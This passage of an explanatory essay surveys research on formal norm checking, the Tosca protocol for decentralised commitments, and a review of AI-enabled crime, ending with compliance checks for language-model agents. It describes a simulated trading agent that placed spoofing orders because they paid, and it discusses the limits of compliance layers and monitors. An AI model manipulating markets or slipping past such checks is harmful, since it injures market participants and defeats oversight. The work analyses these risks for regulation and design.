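A compiler generates the logic program, but users still have to express each law in the framework's specification language. This work is slow and requires people who understand both law and logic. Researchers have been formalizing laws since at least 1986, when Marek Sergot and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program.

Some researchers now give the task to language models. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses them to translate legal text into a logic of obligations and permissions in which one rule can override another, which suits laws with many exceptions. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) uses AI agents to formalize the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and humans to verify the results.

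Neither output would fit directly into King's framework. In 2017 King and colleagues knew of no version of defeasible deontic logic that handled norms about norms or norm abstraction. But changing the output format is probably the easier part, because a model that can write rules in one formal language can usually learn another.

How much a language model helps with counts-as rules depends on where the rules come from. Some are in the legal text. The UK regulations define "communications data" in a single sentence, and a person can check a model's translation against it in a minute. Others are interpretations, such as the rule that an obligation to process data without consent counts as unfair processing. A model could propose many of these, with arguments for each, but the Charter's text does not settle which are correct. Checking them means reading the case law closely, and the consent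 rule shows that experts can get this wrong even with the judgment in front of them.

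## From norm checking to AI ethics and AI-crime

The data retention case concerns laws written for people and companies. At the end of their 2017 paper, King and colleagues suggest applying the same method to societies of artificial agents and name two existing proposals it could support.

One proposal is what Pitt and colleagues called polycentric governance. A large system of agents may need different rules in different places, so each part has its own institution, and higher institutions state in abstract terms what the local rules should achieve. King's plan for the SHINE sensor networks already had this structure. The other proposal is OMNI, a method for designing organisations of agents that Virginia Dignum, Javier Vázquez-Salceda and Frank Dignum published in 2004. The designer starts with statutes, which set out the organisation's values, objectives and context, then writes abstract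 norms to implement the statutes and concrete norms to implement the abstract ones. According to the title page of King's thesis, Virginia Dignum later co-supervised his doctorate with Birna van Riemsdijk.

OMNI works down from values to concrete rules, and norm abstraction goes the other way, from concrete rules up to their abstract meaning. A designer could therefore write the rules with OMNI and use King's program to check whether the concrete norms still comply with the abstract ones.

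An artificial society would remove one difficulty of the legal case, which is that an encoder can misread what courts have decided the Charter means. The designer of an online market can stipulate which messages count as a bid. In an open system, however, the agents may belong to strangers who have nobody they all trust to record events.

### Commitments without a central rule-keeper

The compliance checker needs a single trace that contains every relevant event. In a decentralised system each agent knows only the messages it has sent or received, so no agent has the whole trace. During his time at Lancaster, King worked on this problem for commitments, which are conditional promises from one agent, the debtor, to another, the creditor. King, Günay and colleagues, in *Tosca*, published in 2017, give the example of a merchant's commitment to a customer:

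- A price quote creates the commitment.
- Payment within ten time units of the quote detaches it, which means that the merchant now has to deliver.
- Shipment within five time units of the payment discharges it.

If the customer does not pay in time, the commitment expires. If the customer pays but the goods do not ship in time, the merchant violates the commitment.

Now suppose the customer pays an escrow service, which holds the money for the merchant. The customer expects the goods to ship within five time units, but the merchant has not heard about the payment and could violate the commitment without realising it.

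King and colleagues call the solution "alignment". If the creditor can tell that a commitment exists, is detached or is violated, the debtor must be able to tell too. If the debtor can tell that it is discharged or has expired, the creditor must be able to tell too. The requirement is deliberately one-sided, so a merchant who has just sent a quote can know about the commitment before the customer does. This does no harm because the customer does not yet expect anything.

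Tosca takes the messages that the agents can exchange, together with their commitments, and works out which extra messages they need. It breaks each commitment into instructions of the form al(a, E, b), meaning that if a knows that E has happened, b must be able to find out. In the escrow case, one instruction is:

al(customer, payEscrow[, quote + 10], merchant)

This requires the merchant to be able to learn of a payment within ten time units of the quote. To judge that, the merchant must know about both the payment and the quote, so Tosca splits the instruction in two. The merchant already knows about the quote, having sent it, but it neither sends nor receives the payment message. Tosca therefore adds a message in which the customer tells the merchant about the payment.

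Exceptions require messages in both directions. In another example, a shipper discharges a commitment to a merchant by sending the goods on time, unless the merchant reports damage soon afterwards. The merchant must be able to learn of the shipment, and the shipper of the damage. If the shipper could not learn of the damage, it would think the commitment discharged when the merchant knew it was not.

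King and colleagues sketch proofs of two results. The first is that the extra messages never introduce contradictory information or a deadlock into a set of messages that had neither. The second is that, whatever the agents have said so far, some continuation brings them into alignment. This second result assumes that time limits are much longer than message delays and differences between the agents' clocks. It also doesn't guarantee that the agents will align, because they may not send the extra messages. For example, a customer who hoped to catch the merchant out could keep quiet about the payment. King and colleagues accept this, describing alignment as "possible but not regimented", which fits King's preference in the thesis for rules that agents can break. Tosca makes a violation visible to both sides, but it doesn't model penalties and so doesn't determine what happens next.

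The paper cites King's thesis and the 2017 compliance paper for their use of constitutive rules to interpret norms. It compares Searle's separation of constitutive rules from norms with its own separation of messages from commitments. Unlike King's earlier research, Tosca has no higher-order norms or norm abstraction. Chopra and Singh have continued this work without King. *Azorus*, by Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, presents a way to program agents that reason about both their goals and their commitments.

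### Which crimes might need AI

At Oxford, King joined a project on the ethical and social implications of AI, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. His best-documented work there is *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2019), a literature review with Nikita Aggarwal, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi. They looked for crimes that AI might make possible and for ways to deal with them.

In October 2017, King and his co-authors searched five academic databases. A general search for AI and crime mostly found work on preventing crime, so they searched again for each area of crime in *Archbold*, the standard practitioners' book on English criminal law. They kept acts that were plausible with existing technology, required AI as an essential factor and were crimes under domestic law.

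The searches returned results for five areas of crime: commerce and financial markets, drugs, offences against the person, sexual offences, and theft and fraud. They returned nothing significant for nine others, including money laundering and criminal damage. This does not mean that AI was useless for those crimes, because each search included the word "ethics" and could easily have missed technical papers. The authors did later add some sources by hand.

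The review identifies four general threats:

- Emergence means that agents may behave in more sophisticated ways than their design suggests, especially when several of them interact.
- Liability is a problem because most serious crimes require both a guilty act and a guilty mind. A person may intend a crime that a machine carries out, or a machine may do something criminal that nobody intended or foresaw.
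- Monitoring is difficult when investigators cannot trace an act to a person, keep up with the speed and number of agents, or see conduct that spans several systems. For example, copying somebody's profile from one social network to another deceives more people than copying it within the same network.
- Psychology covers programs that win people's trust in order to manipulate them, and humanlike machines that might make some crimes seem normal. King and colleagues call the second possibility speculation.

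Financial markets are the only area in which they find three of these threats together: emergence, liability and monitoring.

### The trading agent that placed false orders

King and colleagues' main example of emergence is spoofing, in which a trader places orders they don't intend to complete. A trader who wants to buy cheaply can place a large order to sell, wait for the price to fall, cancel the order and buy. In their account, a simulated agent happened to place false orders while trying out various actions, and continued because they were profitable. If so, an agent programmed to seek profit could manipulate the market even if its programmer never thought of it.

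The study behind this example supports a narrower conclusion. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) modelled a market as a small grid in which each position stood for a different mix of two contracts. The agent could buy or sell either contract, honestly or by manipulation, or do nothing. Each manipulative action stood for the whole sequence of placing a false order, cancelling it and trading at a better price, so the agent in this version did not have to invent spoofing. It also did not explore the market, because the researchers calculated the best action in each position from a complete description of how the market worked.

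When manipulation cost no more than honest trading, false orders were among the best choices in most positions. From one position, they took the agent to its target in two steps. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues then added a fine, raising the cost of each manipulative action from 1 to 4.53. Honest trading became the best choice in every position, although reaching the target from that same position now took four steps. Making manipulation less reliable did not eliminate it, and the best strategy still included some false orders even when each had only a 10 per cent chance of working.

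The study shows that an agent with an innocent goal may manipulate a market if it can do so cheaply. It does not show the more worrying claim, that the agent would discover manipulation by combining ordinary orders. The study also gives some support for enforcement, since the agent could still break the rule but the fine was enough to change its best strategy. However, the model assumes that the regulator catches and fines every manipulative action.

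In a real market, detection would be the difficult part. An institution written in InstAL could start a fluent when a trader cancels a large sell order, and count a purchase as spoofing while that fluent holds. But an honest trader who changed her mind would produce the same trace. The legal definition of manipulation requires an intention to deceive, which is not an observable event. The check could find suspicious trades for a regulator to investigate, but it could not establish guilt.

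### Proposals for keeping agents within the law

The proposal closest to King's earlier research is what the AI-crime paper calls a run-time legal compliance layer, which is software that uses a formal statement of the law to restrict an agent's behaviour while it runs. Some versions remove unlawful steps from the agent's plans. Others use temporal logic to select or generate plans that provably comply. In a system of several agents, the layer can also change one agent's plan to prevent a harmful result that the agents would otherwise produce together.

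King and colleagues doubt that the proofs fully apply to real settings, but their main objection is legal. Such a layer is a form of regimentation. Following the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, they argue that people can contest the application of a law in court but cannot contest code in the same way. In his thesis, King objected instead that regimentation prevents justified violations. A program that only reports violations, such as his compliance checker, avoids much of both problems because an agent can still break the rule and a judge can still reject the report.

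An owner willing to break the law could also leave the layer out. In response, King and colleagues discuss a proposal by Cliff and Northrop that regulators should test new trading algorithms in a simulated market before allowing them into a real one. They warn that simulations are poor at specific predictions because markets are chaotic, but think that a simulation could still reveal what kinds of harmful behaviour are possible. Their answer is incomplete, because testing would stop a dishonest owner only if exchanges could keep unapproved algorithms out.

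Another proposal, from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, would require designers to make agents refuse criminal orders unless the person deploying them explicitly overrides the refusal. The override would be evidence of intent. This would mainly help settle liability, but it also requires the agent to do some legal reasoning, because it has to recognise a criminal order before it can refuse one.

Arkin's proposal does not help when nobody intended the crime. For those cases, King and colleagues consider holding developers or users liable if the harm was a natural and probable consequence of their negligence or recklessness. They note that it may be unclear who wrote the relevant code or how much the system changed through later learning. In a short summary of the research, *Asking “Whodunnit?” in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi (2019) concludes that legal responsibility must stay with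 the people who design, develop and deploy the technology.

The review also describes four ways to improve monitoring.

| Proposal | How it would work | Doubt raised by King and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised predictors | Look for signs specific to one crime, such as a company with no audit committee | The fraud research does not specify which of managers' moral values predict fraud |
| Simulation | Discover patterns of criminal behaviour in a model | Investigators may be unable to link real orders or accounts to one person or company |
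| Traces in components | Put watermarks or other identifying marks in software and hardware | Nobody controls everyone who makes the components |
| Cross-system monitoring | One system passes information to another, which judges it and reports back | None specific to this proposal |

In the last proposal, from Ben van Lier, a social media site might send posts about a company to a stock market, which would judge whether they were part of a scheme to inflate the share price and, if so, tell the site to act. Like Tosca's extra messages, this works only if the party with the information chooses to pass it on.

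### How much of the norm research carries over

The AI-crime paper cites two papers on agents that reason about complying with norms, as examples of the compliance layer. Van Riemsdijk, King's co-supervisor, wrote both with Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and others. For regimentation, King and colleagues cite a 2013 volume on normative multi-agent systems that the 2017 compliance paper also cites.

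They do not cite King's own papers or anything by De Vos, Padget, Li, Jonker or Virginia Dignum. They also do not mention counts-as rules, higher-order norms or norm abstraction. The only documented links are some work by one former colleague and a shared source on the field.

The trading example raises the question of whether an agent's actions amount to something prohibited, which a counts-as rule settles, and the doubts about regimentation also resemble the thesis. But these concerns are common in the field, and the paper has four authors, so nothing in it shows that King brought them from Delft.

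### The paper on AI for social good

The link is weaker still in *How to Design AI for Social Good* (2020), which King wrote with Floridi, Josh Cowls and Taddeo. They reviewed 27 projects and identified seven factors that designers should consider, two of which are relevant to norm checking.

One is falsifiability. Designers should state their critical requirements so that a test could show they are unmet, and test them in gradually wider settings. Floridi and colleagues include formal verification among the possible methods, but warn that a proof holds only if its assumptions do. They describe software that planned patrols for wildlife rangers and assumed that the ground was fairly flat. Its supposedly optimal routes were wrong, which the developers discovered by testing them in the field. The soundness theorem in King's 2017 paper also depends on its assumptions.

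The other factor is who decides what words mean. Researchers have built software that uses past cases to predict the legal meaning of "violation". Floridi and colleagues argue that using such software to define the term would limit judges' ability to reinterpret it, because "only legally empowered agents can define the legal meaning of 'violation'". This restriction resembles the way InstAL handles powers. The paper cites the AI-crime paper, Dennis and colleagues' study of formal verification, and an AI ethics framework that Virginia Dignum co-wrote, but it doesn't cite InstAL or King's research on norms.

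The argument applies to the data retention case. If a public body had adopted King's formal Charter as the official test of compliance, the mistaken consent rule would have gained legal force.

### Agents that act through language

Some of the AI-crime paper's assumptions about technology are now out of date. King and colleagues doubted that a program could manipulate an individual through a long conversation, and expected criminals to need a person to help the program. Current language models can sustain such conversations without that help. They can also act as agents that write code, run commands and use other people's services, which makes several assumptions of formal norm checking less likely to hold.

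A checker starts with a known list of events, but an agent that writes its own programs can do things nobody thought to list. One solution is to check the agent's use of tools, such as sending an email or running a command, since the number of tools is limited. However, "run a command" covers both deleting a temporary file and connecting to a stranger's computer, so the checker also has to interpret the command. King's version of InstAL allows whatever is not prohibited, so it would not report an unforeseen use of a listed tool.

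The checker also needs to know the context. Suppose a company asks an agent to attack a copy of its network as a security test, and prohibits it from entering any outside system. The same command is legitimate against a machine in the copy and a violation against any other machine. A counts-as rule can express this easily:

connect(m) counts as unauthorisedAccess(m), in the context that m is not part of the test

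The result depends on an accurate list of the machines in the test. If somebody includes an outside machine by mistake, even a sound program will report no violation. The agent's belief that it is in a simulation would be an even worse basis for the check, since the agent may be wrong about the fact that makes its behaviour unlawful.

A further difficulty is that agents may not agree on what a message means. Tosca's messages have fixed fields, such as an order number and a price, so both agents can tell when a quote has created a commitment. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language may write "Friday should be fine", which one side could take as a promise and the other as a guess. Another language model could decide which it was, but its decision would then serve as a counts-as rule that nobody had written down or checked, and the proofs would cover only what happened afterwards.

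Meanings can also change after deployment. Floridi and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users how to reply to them and soon repeated offensive language. Checking Tay's initial behaviour would have revealed little about what it learned later.

These problems are smaller where an agent has to act through a narrow interface. For example, a company could let an agent plan purchases in any way but send every payment through a system that records the amount, the recipient and who approved it. A rule such as "payments above £1,000 require prior approval" then refers to a few well-defined events, which the program can check without any record of how the agent reached its decision. The program still cannot check whether the person who approved the payment understood what it was for.
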